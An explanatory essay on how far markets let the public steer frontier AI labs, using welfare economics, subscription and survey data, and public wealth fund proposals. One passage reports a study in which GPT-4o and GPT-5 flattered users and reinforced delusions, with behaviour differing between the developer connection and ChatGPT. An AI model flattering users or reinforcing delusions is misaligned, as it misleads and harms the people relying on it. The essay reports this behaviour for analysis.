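# Markets as a channel for collective direction of AI development

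## What it means for markets to direct AI development

Collective direction of AI development means that people in general, not only company leaders, influence which AI systems companies build, how fast they build them and with what safeguards. People can exert this influence through elections and laws, and also through markets, by deciding what to buy from AI companies, what to refuse, where to put their savings and how to vote the shares they own. Together, these market decisions supply much of the money that funds frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They do not necessarily steer the labs' work, because a company can get all its money from customers and still learn very little about what they want it to build next.

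### Voting and the market

The economist Kenneth Arrow began *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) by remarking that a capitalist democracy has essentially two methods of making social choices (Gaertner, *Discussion of Arrow's Paper*, 1997). Voting is typically used for "political" decisions and the market for "economic" ones. Arrow's earlier article, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, opens with the same remark and contrasts both methods with dictatorship, where one person decides, and convention, where people follow a shared code, such as a religious one. Unlike dictatorship and convention, voting and the market have to combine the tastes of many people who may disagree.

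Majority voting can fail to combine individual preferences into a consistent social ranking. Arrow imagines three people choosing among three policies, say disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first person ranks them in that order. The second prefers cold war, then hot war, then disarmament, and the third prefers hot war, then disarmament, then cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Arrow claims more generally that any method that derives a social choice from individual rankings and meets certain natural conditions will produce an inconsistent result for some set of rankings.

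James Buchanan, another economist, thought this a strange worry. He replied in 1954 that voting and the market rest on an individualism that "presumes no social utility", a line that the economics blogger DBx (2017) reprints in *Quotation of the Day…*. If society has no single will, neither method fails by not finding it. Collective direction in the modest sense used above doesn't require a single will either, only that the views of a great many people make some difference to what companies build.

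People often describe the market as a ballot in which each dollar is a vote. In an essay published in French as *Vote et marché*, Buchanan (2018) called this analogy at best partly apt and likely to hide differences. One clear difference is that market influence is dollar-weighted, meaning it grows with the money a person spends or invests, and people have very unequal amounts to spend.

A less obvious difference is that markets respond to only some of a person's preferences. In Arrow's terms, a person's tastes rank possible states of society by what that person would consume in each, while values add the person's standards of fairness and other views about how things ought to be. According to Arrow, the market mechanism takes only tastes into account. For example, someone may enjoy looking at a neighbour's well-kept lawn, but in a free market that preference plays no direct part in what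 happens to the lawn. Similarly, someone may find a chatbot useful and also believe that nobody should build a much more powerful one. Their monthly payment reflects the chatbot's usefulness to them but not that belief.

Arrow's statement is too strong as a description of actual shoppers, since some people do pay more, or go without, for moral reasons. Even then, their convictions affect the market only to the extent that they are willing to do so. It is also not obvious that every conviction should count. Arrow notes that, formally, a householder's dislike of factory smoke looks just like a distaste for other people's religion on another continent, and that deciding which of them is relevant to policy is itself a value judgement. Economics alone therefore cannot settle whether one person's objection to another's use of AI is a legitimate claim or none of the objector's business.

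### What a price carries

The classic argument for the market as a way of using what people know is the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that nobody knows all the available resources, so the economic problem is not one of calculating their best use. Much of the useful knowledge in an economy concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which tramp steamers are sailing half empty. A central board cannot gather this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and those details may be what matters.

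Prices get around this difficulty. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. Tin becomes more expensive, so manufacturers use less of it and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those. Hardly anyone involved needs to know why the price of tin rose. Hayek compares the producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials, and says it is "more than a metaphor" to call the price system a system of telecommunications. The information that a price, or a change in sales, gives producers and investors is now called a price signal.

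Hayek admired how little each participant in a market has to know. The tin market works because people can respond to a shortage without caring what caused it. This is a handicap for anyone hoping to steer a technology, because the reasons behind customers' choices then matter. When a customer leaves an AI company because its safety testing seems careless, the sales figures don't record that reason. Revenue falls by the same amount if the customer found the service too expensive or finished the dissertation it was helping with.

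Hayek's defence of the price system is also awkward support for the idea that markets can direct AI development. He offered it as an answer to people who demanded "conscious direction" of the economy. He valued prices because they let individuals fit their plans together without anyone controlling the whole, and usually without knowing why they were doing what they did. He did not claim that prices let a society choose where it ends up. A person who buys or boycotts to change the course of AI is trying to send a deliberate message through a system that Hayek praised largely because it doesn't need such messages.

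### Costs that the price leaves out

Prices can also be wrong because they leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, and more competition does not correct this. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives the standard example of a house near a smokestack. The factory pays for its materials and labour but not for the neighbours' spoiled air or medical bills.

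Suppose one more item costs the factory $8 to make, a buyer who values it at $10 pays $9 for it, and the smoke from making it does $3 of harm to the neighbors. The factory and the buyer each gain $1, so the sale goes through, even though the item cost $11 in total and was worth only $10. The factory will keep making such items as long as it bears only $8 of the $11, and in this sense a market produces too much of whatever harms outsiders. It also produces too little of what benefits them. Research, for example, adds to general knowledge that other people use without paying, so companies left to themselves do less of it than would be worthwhile for everyone. AI development can plausibly have both kinds of externality, and the gravest negative one is the risk of a catastrophe.

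Helbling describes two well-known remedies. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm, so that the factory would pay the missing three dollars. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties might bargain instead: a landlord whose rents would rise in cleaner air could pay the factory to make less smoke, and both could gain. Coase's remedy requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs and no serious uncertainty or hidden information. A landlord and a factory may meet these conditions, but a few companies and several billion people who might bear some risk of unknown size almost certainly cannot.

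Externalities also weaken the case for markets that people build on Hayek's work. Benson (2024), in *Epistemic problems in Hayek's defence of free markets*, argues that the kinds of knowledge problem Hayek raised against government action count equally against his own conclusion. When there are externalities, nobody knows enough to say whether more regulated or less regulated markets do more for people's welfare. This argument removes the presumption that an outcome serves people's ends because they reached it by free exchange, but it doesn't support the idea that regulators would do better.

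### Exit and voice

Dissatisfied customers can press a firm to change as well as stop paying it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a disappointing firm or other organisation. Exit is leaving, as when a customer goes to a competitor or a parent moves a child from a public school to a private one. Voice is trying to change the organisation from within or by complaining directly. Hirschman thought economists had studied exit and assumed that anyone who stayed put up with the problem. Drivers who suspect their cars are dangerous can buy another make, but they can also band together and press the manufacturer to build safer ones.

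Exit is powerful but blunt, because most people who leave have no interest in improving what they have left, and their departure gives managers little idea of what went wrong. Voice is more informative but takes more effort, and it matters most where leaving is hard or impossible. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight, but when leaving is easy, fewer people stay to complain.

In a market with few sellers, the balance may shift towards voice. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models complaint as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers, and predicts that complaints are more likely in concentrated markets. It tests the model on tweets to major American airlines and finds that customers tweeted more when quality fell. The result applies only partly to AI, because a customer who asks an AI company to slow down is asking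 for something the company does not already mean to sell, whereas an airline already means to sell flights that run on time.

For an investor, exit means selling shares or refusing to invest, and voice means voting shares or arguing with management. A large customer uses voice when it negotiates a contract. Someone who has never bought the product and owns no shares has nothing to withdraw and no say in shareholder votes or contract negotiations, however strongly they object.

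### From a preference to a decision

A preference therefore affects AI development in several steps. People express it by buying, refusing to buy or investing. This changes the company's revenue or its cost of capital (the return investors require before they will fund it). Someone at the lab then notices the change, forms a view of what caused it and makes a different decision. Voice can shorten this process by stating the reason, though managers are more likely to listen when money is also at stake.

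Customers' preferences can lose much of their force before they affect a lab's decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 percent of a lab's customers want it to test its models for longer before release, and that one in twenty of those customers cancels over the issue. If all customers pay the same, the lab loses 3 percent of its revenue. If a discount then attracts new customers who make up half of that loss, the shortfall falls to 1.5 percent. Economists use the term leakage for the part of one buyer's or investor's restraint that is undone because others buy or invest more. If managers would delay a release only for a loss of 10 percent, the customers' view has changed nothing, even though a poll would have shown that a clear majority held it.

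Several kinds of actor stand along the route:

- Individual users are numerous and spend little each, and many use free services and so send no payment to withdraw.
- Businesses buy in larger amounts, sometimes on terms they negotiate, and often build a lab's model into products of their own, which puts another company between the lab and the final user.
- Governments buy too. Here Arrow's two methods meet, because voters choose the officials who spend the money.
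- Investors decide whether a lab can raise funds and at what cost. Many of them manage the savings of people who have never expressed a view on AI.
- Suppliers of chips and computing sit on the other side of the ledger, as sellers to the labs, and can affect development through their prices, their capacity and their choice of customers.

These actors might also steer different things, which a general claim about whether customers influence AI can obscure. Product features are the simplest case, because a buyer can compare two services and pay for the one with better privacy settings. Permitted uses come next, since a contract can forbid a lab to train on a client's records, or a lab can refuse to sell for some purposes. Buyers have less direct influence over the kind of capability a lab pursues, such as a narrow medical tool or a system that acts by itself across many tasks, because the lab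 commits to it before there is anything to sell.

Customers have even less direct influence over the pace of development, because they buy the resulting product and seldom the pace itself. They might favour a slower company, but its rivals can carry on. Customers have the least influence over whether development stops, because no one sells a product whose purchase means that nobody will build a certain system. If stopping made the world safer, that safety would be what economists call a public good. Helbling explains that nobody can exclude others from the benefit of such a good, and that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for anyone else. Each beneficiary then has a reason to let others pay, so the market may supply none of it even if everyone wants it.

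### Four questions for each route

Four questions help to judge any particular route from the public to a lab.

1. Whose preferences count?
2. Does the transaction express those preferences?
3. Does the signal reach the decision?
4. Does it cover harm to outsiders?

The answers can differ. Suppose a bank makes a lab promise, in a large contract, not to train on the bank's data. The bank has said exactly what it wants, and the lab has had to make a decision to win the business. The contract is an excellent channel for the bank but a narrow one for the public, since the preference is the bank's own. A pension fund is roughly the opposite. The money belongs to many people, but they put it there to pay for retirement, and a manager they have never met decides how to vote the shares.

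Unlike the first three questions, the fourth would not be answered by a better signal. Even if every customer's wishes reached the lab in full and the lab acted on all of them, customers might want a cheap and powerful product whose risks fall mostly on other people, and the lab would then build it.

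## How spending power weights people's preferences

Customers with more money have more influence on what a market produces. A seller with one item and two interested buyers sells it to whoever will pay more. What people will pay depends on how much they want the item and what else they must give up to buy it. A student and a banker may want the same AI tutor equally, but if it costs $50 a month, the student is far more likely to go without.

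### Negishi's weights

Economists can say exactly how large the banker's advantage is, at least in an idealised market. Takashi Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that the outcome of perfect competition is the one that a planner would choose in order to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

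Here U₁ is the first person's utility, a number for how well the outcome satisfies that person's own preferences, and a₁ is the weight on it. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility they would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar usually matters more to a poorer person, so poorer people get smaller weights. The weights describe how much a planner would have to favor some people over others to judge the market's outcome best, though nobody actually sets them.

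DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, gives a short derivation. Suppose the planner moves a tiny amount of some good, say an hour of computing, from Ann to Bob. If the market outcome already maximises W, moving the hour in either direction cannot raise W, so Ann's weighted loss must equal Bob's weighted gain. Ann and Bob face the same price, and each has bought computing up to the point where another hour is worth no more to them than anything else the money would buy. The hour's utility to each of them is therefore its price times their marginal utility of income. The price cancels, which leaves

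a(Ann) / a(Bob) = Bob's marginal utility of income / Ann's marginal utility of income.

If a dollar matters ten times as much to Bob as to Ann, Ann's utility counts ten times as much as Bob's.

Calculating the weights requires a formula for utility. A common choice is the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount of utility. One more dollar then adds 1/m to the utility of someone who spends m dollars, so that person's weight is m, and influence is proportional to spending power. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) works through an example with logarithmic utility, two goods and two consumers, in which each consumer's weight determines their share of total income.

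In a group of 99 people with $100 each and one person with $10,000, the 99 have a combined weight of 9,900 and the one has a weight of 10,000, so the rich person slightly outweighs everyone else combined. Moving a dollar from the rich person to a poor one would reduce the rich person's utility by 1/10,000 of a unit and raise the poor person's by 1/100, a hundred times as much. A planner who weighted people equally would make the transfer. With the market's weights, the loss (10,000 × 1/10,000) and the gain (100 × 1/100) both equal one, so the transfer looks pointless. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* concludes that the market gives the greatest weight to the desires of the people who need goods least.

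The logarithm is a fairly mild assumption. If utility is −1/m instead, an extra dollar adds 1/m² and a person's weight becomes m², so the rich person outweighs the other 99 by about 101 to one. Each person's budget is unchanged, but the planner has to favor the rich much more to approve of what people buy.

Negishi's proof requires perfect competition and non-increasing returns (doubling all inputs at most doubles output). DeLong's conditions also rule out externalities. Frontier AI violates all of these conditions. Training a model is a large one-time cost, while serving another customer costs comparatively little, which favours a few large sellers. The real market for AI therefore need not maximise even this lopsided sum.

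### Buchanan's comparison, tested on AI

Buchanan thought that people who talked about dollar votes noticed this inequality and little else. His 1954 paper "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market" lists six differences between the two methods, five of which would remain even if everyone had the same income. He thought the market had the advantage on most of those five.

One advantage of buying over voting is that a buyer knows the direct result of a purchase, while a voter cannot know which option will win. Buyers also bear the cost of their own choices, so Buchanan expected them to weigh the alternatives more carefully. Both points hold for someone choosing between two chatbots, but not for someone who cancels a subscription to slow AI development, because that person is certain to lose the chatbot and doesn't know whether development will slow.

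Another advantage of markets is that they can serve minorities. A voter on the losing side has to live with the winner's policy, but a shopper who prefers an unusual product can buy it even if everyone else buys something different. Buchanan admitted an exception where production is indivisible, because a maker will stop producing something if too few people buy it. He thought this milder than losing a vote, since the remaining buyers could at least get the product while it lasted. The exception matters a lot for AI, because a frontier model is among the least divisible products. A few thousand speakers of a small language may be able to pay for an adapted version of an existing model, but not for a frontier model built around their needs.

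Defenders of markets also say that prices reflect how strongly people feel. Buchanan makes the related point that people can divide their money among many things but usually cannot divide a vote. Someone who cares a great deal about a product can therefore spend more on it. This works well when businesses pay for AI by the amount they use, but badly when customers pay a flat subscription. At $20 a month, a person who would have paid $25 and a person who would have paid $400 both pay the company $20.

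The most serious difficulty for AI is that some outcomes are the same for everyone. Neighbours can use different models, one cautious and one reckless, but they have to live with the same rate of AI progress. In Buchanan's example of this kind of case, a businessman who advertises on a billboard may still vote to ban billboards, because he thinks a ban would be better for the group or expects to do better himself under a rule that binds everyone. Producers in a competitive industry might likewise vote to limit everyone's output, though none would gain by cutting production alone. An AI company, or a business that feels it must adopt AI because its rivals have, could be in the same position.

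Buchanan also thought that people may rank the options differently when they know they are choosing for a group, drawing more on what Arrow called their values and less on their tastes. His example is a man who votes for Prohibition while still visiting his bootlegger and feels no inconsistency. Someone who pays for a chatbot and would vote to delay a more powerful one can likewise feel no inconsistency.

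Buchanan, who did not oppose voting, expected voters to prefer it to the market when separate market choices produce results that conflict with what many voters see as their own interest. By that test, the market is well suited to deciding what features a chatbot has, but not how fast the whole AI field moves.

### What users value and what they pay

People affect a company's revenue only by what they pay, and many users of AI pay nothing. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated how much value users get from AI without paying for it. They surveyed about 1,500 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1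 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused at each amount.

The median, the sum half of users would accept, rose from $3.39 a month in 2025 to $11.48 in 2026, and the mean rose from $98 to $124.50. Multiplying the 2026 mean by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives a value of about $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025.

The mean is so far above the median because a minority of users place a very high value on the tools. About 12 percent of those offered $500 turned it down. The calculation caps every valuation at $500, so these people contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean, or nearly half. The total is therefore weighted by dollars, and a typical user accounts for little of it. Adding up dollars also generally understates value to poor people, because someone short of money will accept less for the same sacrifice. In this survey, though,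 income made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for how people used AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at $14.2 billion in 2025. The estimated value to American users alone that year was about eight times as much. The revenue figure is weak because it comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner of "end-user spending", a term that can include businesses. The value estimate is also hypothetical, since it comes from a survey that asked people to imagine giving up the tools. People generally demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so companies could not collect the whole amount by charging more. Even if the true value were half the estimate, it would still be about four times the revenue.

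This is a bargain for users, but it also makes revenue a poor guide to how much different people value AI. Among respondents with similar backgrounds and habits, paid subscribers' median valuation of AI was only about $2.90 a month higher than non-subscribers'. How often people used the tools made a much larger difference, with regular users' median valuation about $37 a month above that of infrequent users.

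### Whose money reaches the labs

Businesses and governments can far outweigh individuals. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, gives some idea of how large their purchases can be. According to a summary of the bill, anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI services would have to report the purchase to the tax authorities. About 104,000 people with $20-a-month subscriptions together pay that much in a year. If the large buyer and the subscribers want different things, a lab that looks only at revenue has no reason to side with the subscribers.

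Individual and business spending also overlap. Nearly half of the people in the 2026 survey used AI for work, and the survey counted people as paid subscribers even if their employer paid. An employee may have strong opinions about the company's AI system, but the employer decides whether to buy it. Officials decide on government contracts, and taxpayers fund them whether or not they use AI.

About three quarters of the users in the survey had no paid subscription. A lab may still care about free users as possible subscribers, as a source of data or as an audience for advertising. Spending power still matters with advertising, because advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy something. The advertisers' own preferences also count, such as a preference for users who stay longer.

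People who do not use AI have no weight as customers. At the study's usage rate, that is about 91 million Americans aged 18 to 64. Brynjolfsson and colleagues screened non-users out of the survey, which makes sense for measuring what people would lose without AI. But as a result, the $172 billion includes nothing for a person who would gladly pay $50 a month to have less AI around. The researchers acknowledge that they left out harms and benefits to others, so the figure estimates what AI is worth to its users, not its net value to society.

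Negishi's result explains why poor countries have little weight. With logarithmic utility, 50 people who each live on $1,000 a year have the same combined weight as one person who spends $50,000. In practice, few of the 50 would buy a $20-a-month subscription, because it would take 24 percent of each one's budget, compared with less than half a percent of the rich person's.

Future people have no weight, since they have nothing to spend. Negishi's proof assumes that every consumer has a positive income, so it does not cover anyone not yet born. Their interests affect today's market only if people alive now care enough to spend or save on their behalf. This hardly matters for most products, but it matters a good deal for a technology whose worst risks could affect every later generation.

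### Redistributing income or ownership

If unequal spending power is the problem, the obvious remedy is to make it more equal. Buchanan suggested that voters could first decide how to redistribute income, and then decide which choices to leave to the market. A well-known theorem, stated in Blaug's *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, supports this idea: perfect competition can produce any efficient allocation of resources if a government first makes the right lump-sum transfers. In the example of the hundred people, even a small transfer gives the 99 more combined spending power than the rich person. If the rich person gives up $500 and each of the hundred people receives $5, the 99 together have $10,395 and the rich person has $9,505.

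In 2025 and 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed doing something similar with the ownership of AI, usually through a public wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets for citizens' benefit. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill is the most ambitious. It would take half the stock of every AI company with at least $200 million a year in relevant sales, through a one-time tax paid in shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that an annual dividend of 5 percent could pay every American more than $1,000. Alaska's oil-financed fund, which the bill's supporters cite as a precedent, paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

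The dividend would make spending power somewhat more equal. An extra $1,000 would add 10 percent to the weight of a person who spends $10,000 a year, but only 1 percent to that of a person who spends $100,000. The richer person would then outweigh the poorer one by about nine to one instead of ten to one. But people could spend the dividend on anything, and most would probably have more urgent uses for it than an AI subscription. It also would not help with outcomes that everyone shares, such as the rate of AI progress, because even people with equal incomes cannot each buy a different rate.

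Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, wants the fund to control companies as well as pay dividends. The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt the public. A seven-member commission, with one seat reserved for an AI safety expert, would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress supplies, and the Senate would confirm them. Unlike a dividend, this control could affect decisions about the pace of AI development, but the public's influence would depend on who wins elections and whom they appoint. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) endorses the bill's aims of democratic control and shared wealth but favours a different way of reaching them.

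The companies' own ideas are mostly about money. In April 2026, OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's policy ideas as early and exploratory. The passage of the proposal quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* promises citizens returns and does not mention votes. Gardels adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. Altman later floated a one-off 5 percent stake from all the leading labs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

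Sanders cites Anthropic as another supporter, which overstates its position. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists national funds with AI holdings among several ideas for a future with dramatic job losses, but says they are not necessarily the company's own policies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) went a little further by proposing that existing government-backed savings accounts, which can hold only index funds, be allowed to own stakes in AI companies. It left public wealth funds as a possibility if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

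Critics disagree about what is wrong with these plans. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, objects that they leave the shares with the government and never explain how citizens would get any money. The objection about money is unfair to the Sanders bill, which specifies a dividend, but Stanford is right that no citizen would personally own a share. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, worries instead that government ownership would merge state and corporate power and could lead to pervasive surveillance. 鲍, in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, reports both this warning and President Trump's remark in June 2026 that the public might become partners in the leading AI companies.

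Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, raises the possibility that Anthropic and OpenAI want public investment partly as insurance against regulation. Public ownership could make voters, as well as governments, less willing to regulate. A dividend set at 5 percent of the fund's market value would fall if a safety rule made AI companies less valuable, so everyone who received it would have a financial reason to oppose the rule. Owning part of the industry would give Americans more say over AI, but it might also change their preferences about how AI should develop. People in other countries would bear many of the same risks without receiving the dividend or choosing the officials who appoint the commission.

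## What buyers' choices tell AI companies

Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot buys its accuracy, speed, tone, privacy terms and usage limits, along with whatever safety testing the company did. Sales figures don't show why customers subscribe, partly because a single payment covers all of these things, including some that the customer put up with or never thought about.

### Working out the reason for a sale

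Economists often describe a choice like this by giving each product a score for each customer:

V = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ − ap

Each x measures one attribute, such as accuracy or privacy, and each b is how much the customer cares about it. The price is p, and a is how much the customer minds paying. The customer buys the product with the highest V. The company learns from a sale that its product had the highest V, but not what any of the b's are.

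To estimate those, a company needs to see people choose between products whose attributes vary separately, and the market rarely offers such choices. Ten attributes that can each be good or bad allow 1,024 possible chatbots, but a customer chooses among a handful. A new model is usually more capable than the old one, with a different tone and different testing, and customers get all these changes at once. If one lab has both the most careful testing and the best coding model, its sales don't show which of the two attracted customers.

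Companies can also learn what customers want by giving two versions of a product to different groups of users and comparing the results, or by asking people who cancel why they are leaving. These methods work best for things that users notice in a conversation.

Business purchases are just as hard to interpret. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from firms that connect their own software to AI models and pay by the amount of text processed. Open-source models, which many companies can host, cost about 90 percent less than closed models that score equally well on tests of intelligence, yet they consistently handled less than 30 percent of the text. Buyers evidently pay a lot for something the test scores leave out. It could be reliability, convenience, legal assurances or habit, and a lab that hoped it was safety could not confirm that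 from its revenue.

### Safety that buyers cannot observe

Customers may also want an attribute but be unable to tell which products have it. George Akerlof analysed this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars, whose quality is known to sellers but not to buyers. In his numerical example, the cars' worth to their owners is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, say $2,000, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners of cars worth $1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. The same thing happens at any lower price, and no cars are sold.

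Something similar could happen with safety testing. Suppose thorough testing costs a lab $4 a month per customer, and customers would pay $6 a month more for a product they knew was well tested. If they cannot tell which labs test thoroughly but think half of them do, they will pay only $3 more for any lab's product. A careful lab then loses $1 a month per customer, while a careless one gains $3. As labs cut their testing, customers expect less of it and the extra amount they will pay shrinks. Customers and careful labs would both do better if customers could see which labs test thoroughly.

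Akerlof's argument applies only to the qualities of a chatbot that buyers can't judge. A programmer soon finds out if a model writes bad code, and the lab that sells it will lose that customer. But a user may never find out how readily the model would help a stranger plan a cyberattack, or how carefully the lab looked for such problems. Reputation protects buyers less when failures are rare, since a lab can skimp on safety for years before anything goes wrong. Independent certification is one possible remedy.

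Even specialists have trouble observing how a chatbot behaves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, for behaviour such as flattering users or reinforcing their delusions, using both the ordinary ChatGPT interface and the connection that software developers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developers' connection as in ChatGPT. When the researchers tested the developers' connection two months apart, the behaviour completely reversed. Most automated tests use that connection, so a customer might learn little from a published safety score about the product they actually use.

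### How easily customers leave

Consumers respond strongly to the differences they can see. The most detailed evidence comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses American credit and debit card records from January 2021 to April 2026. The full data cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. The main analysis includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to make it more likely that the card was that person's main one (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). This left 82 million consumers.

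In April 2026, 2.9 percent of them paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. About 2.4 percent paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic, and nearly all paying users had plans that cost $30 a month or less. People who earned over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those who earned under $50,000. The figures leave out free users and subscriptions that employers buy. Bank of America Institute found a similar share, about 3 percent, among the bank's customer households. Paying is more common in Britain, where an estimated one adult in 20 has a personal subscription, according to the University of Warwick's *UK’s AI subscription surge*. There, 16 percent of people in office-based roles subscribe, compared with 2.5 percent of nurses and midwives.

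Most new subscribers leave within a year. Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, gives the study's figures for each company:

| Share of new customers still paying | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 77% | about 65% |
| After 3 months | 65% | about 50% |
| After 6 months | 55% | about 40% |
| After 12 months | about 45% | about 30% |

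Google kept just over 20 percent of its customers for a year. CBS News reported the bank PNC's finding that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average. That average is still compatible with most customers leaving within a year.

Kitson reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who start paying it rises around 25 percent above the usual rate that month and is still 23 percent above it a month later. If 2 in 100 of the rival's customers normally switched each month, about 2.5 in 100 would do so after a release. The number of people is modest, but labs are regularly rewarded for releasing better models and see no such reward for spending another month on tests.

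Consumers are also very sensitive to price. The researchers estimate that a 10 percent price rise reduces demand by 46 percent, an elasticity of about 4.6. At that rate, a lab that added $1 to a $20 subscription to pay for better testing that customers cannot see would lose about 23 percent of its subscribers. Egan and colleagues find that people care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it, so the lab would lose fewer subscribers if its rivals raised their prices too.

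Businesses seem less sensitive to price, at least from day to day. Demirer and colleagues compared how much text firms sent to the same model through different hosting companies as the hosts changed their prices. They estimated an elasticity just above one, so a host that raises its price by 10 percent loses slightly more than 10 percent of its use, and its revenue hardly changes. The researchers call this estimate preliminary because prices can also respond to demand. It also covers only short-run changes, so it may miss firms that need weeks to move their software to another host. The two elasticities describe different products and kinds of buyer, so they do not show that a lab could safely charge businesses more for extra testing.

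A change in sales reveals little about its cause, as the events of early 2026 show. According to Kitson, Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April, following the release of its Claude 4.6 model in February. But OpenAI retired GPT-4o the same month, which angered some of its users, and around that time other people were switching chatbots over a Pentagon contract. The card data cover all of these events, but as Nordqvist points out, card records don't show why someone paid.

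Outside estimates of the size of the change differ. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites a different set of card records, covering 28 million Americans, in which the number of paying Claude customers grew by 75 percent between January and June.

AI companies can also learn from how much their customers spend. In March 2026, OpenAI had about five times as many paying accounts as Anthropic, according to Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*. But the average Anthropic customer spent $63 that month, while the average OpenAI customer spent $22. Frommer attributes the difference to Anthropic persuading people to pay $100 or $200 a month for a tool that makes and does things. If that is right, Anthropic has gained valuable information about demand, mostly from a small group of heavy users who want a more capable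 product.

### What users say they would pay for

Surveys can separate attributes that come bundled in a real subscription. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary plans and could decline both. The plans differed in their monthly price, whether people at the AI company might read the conversations, whether the company used them to train its models, and whether answers included sponsored content.

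Because these attributes varied separately, Zou could estimate b for each one and divide it by a, the weight on price, to get its value in dollars. Users put the highest value, $11.20 a month, on not having humans read their conversations. A plan without human readers was as attractive to them as an otherwise identical plan that had human readers and cost $11.20 less. They valued this privacy more for more sensitive tasks.

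That is more than half the price of a typical subscription, which is hard to reconcile with how readily people leave over small price changes. One reason may be that nobody in the experiment had to pay. Another is that the imaginary plans stated their privacy terms plainly, whereas many people don't know the terms of the service they use. Zou found that nearly everyone worried about privacy, but that knowing a company's policy, not the level of worry, predicted whether someone acted to protect themselves. This is a mild form of Akerlof's problem, in which the information exists but many buyers don't have it when they choose.

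The survey also asked people to rank assistants by trust. Among those who ranked both assistants being compared, 59 percent put Claude above ChatGPT and 66 percent put it above Google's Gemini. Yet only 7 percent of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT. Greater trust was evidently not enough to win Claude most of the customers.

It is also unclear why people trust Claude. Among its users, 76 percent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that using Claude leads people to trust it, but trust could also lead people to use it, and a survey taken at one time cannot establish which explanation is right. Even if Zou is right, people who use an assistant learn how it talks to them and how well it does its work, but not what happens to their data or what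 the model does for other people.

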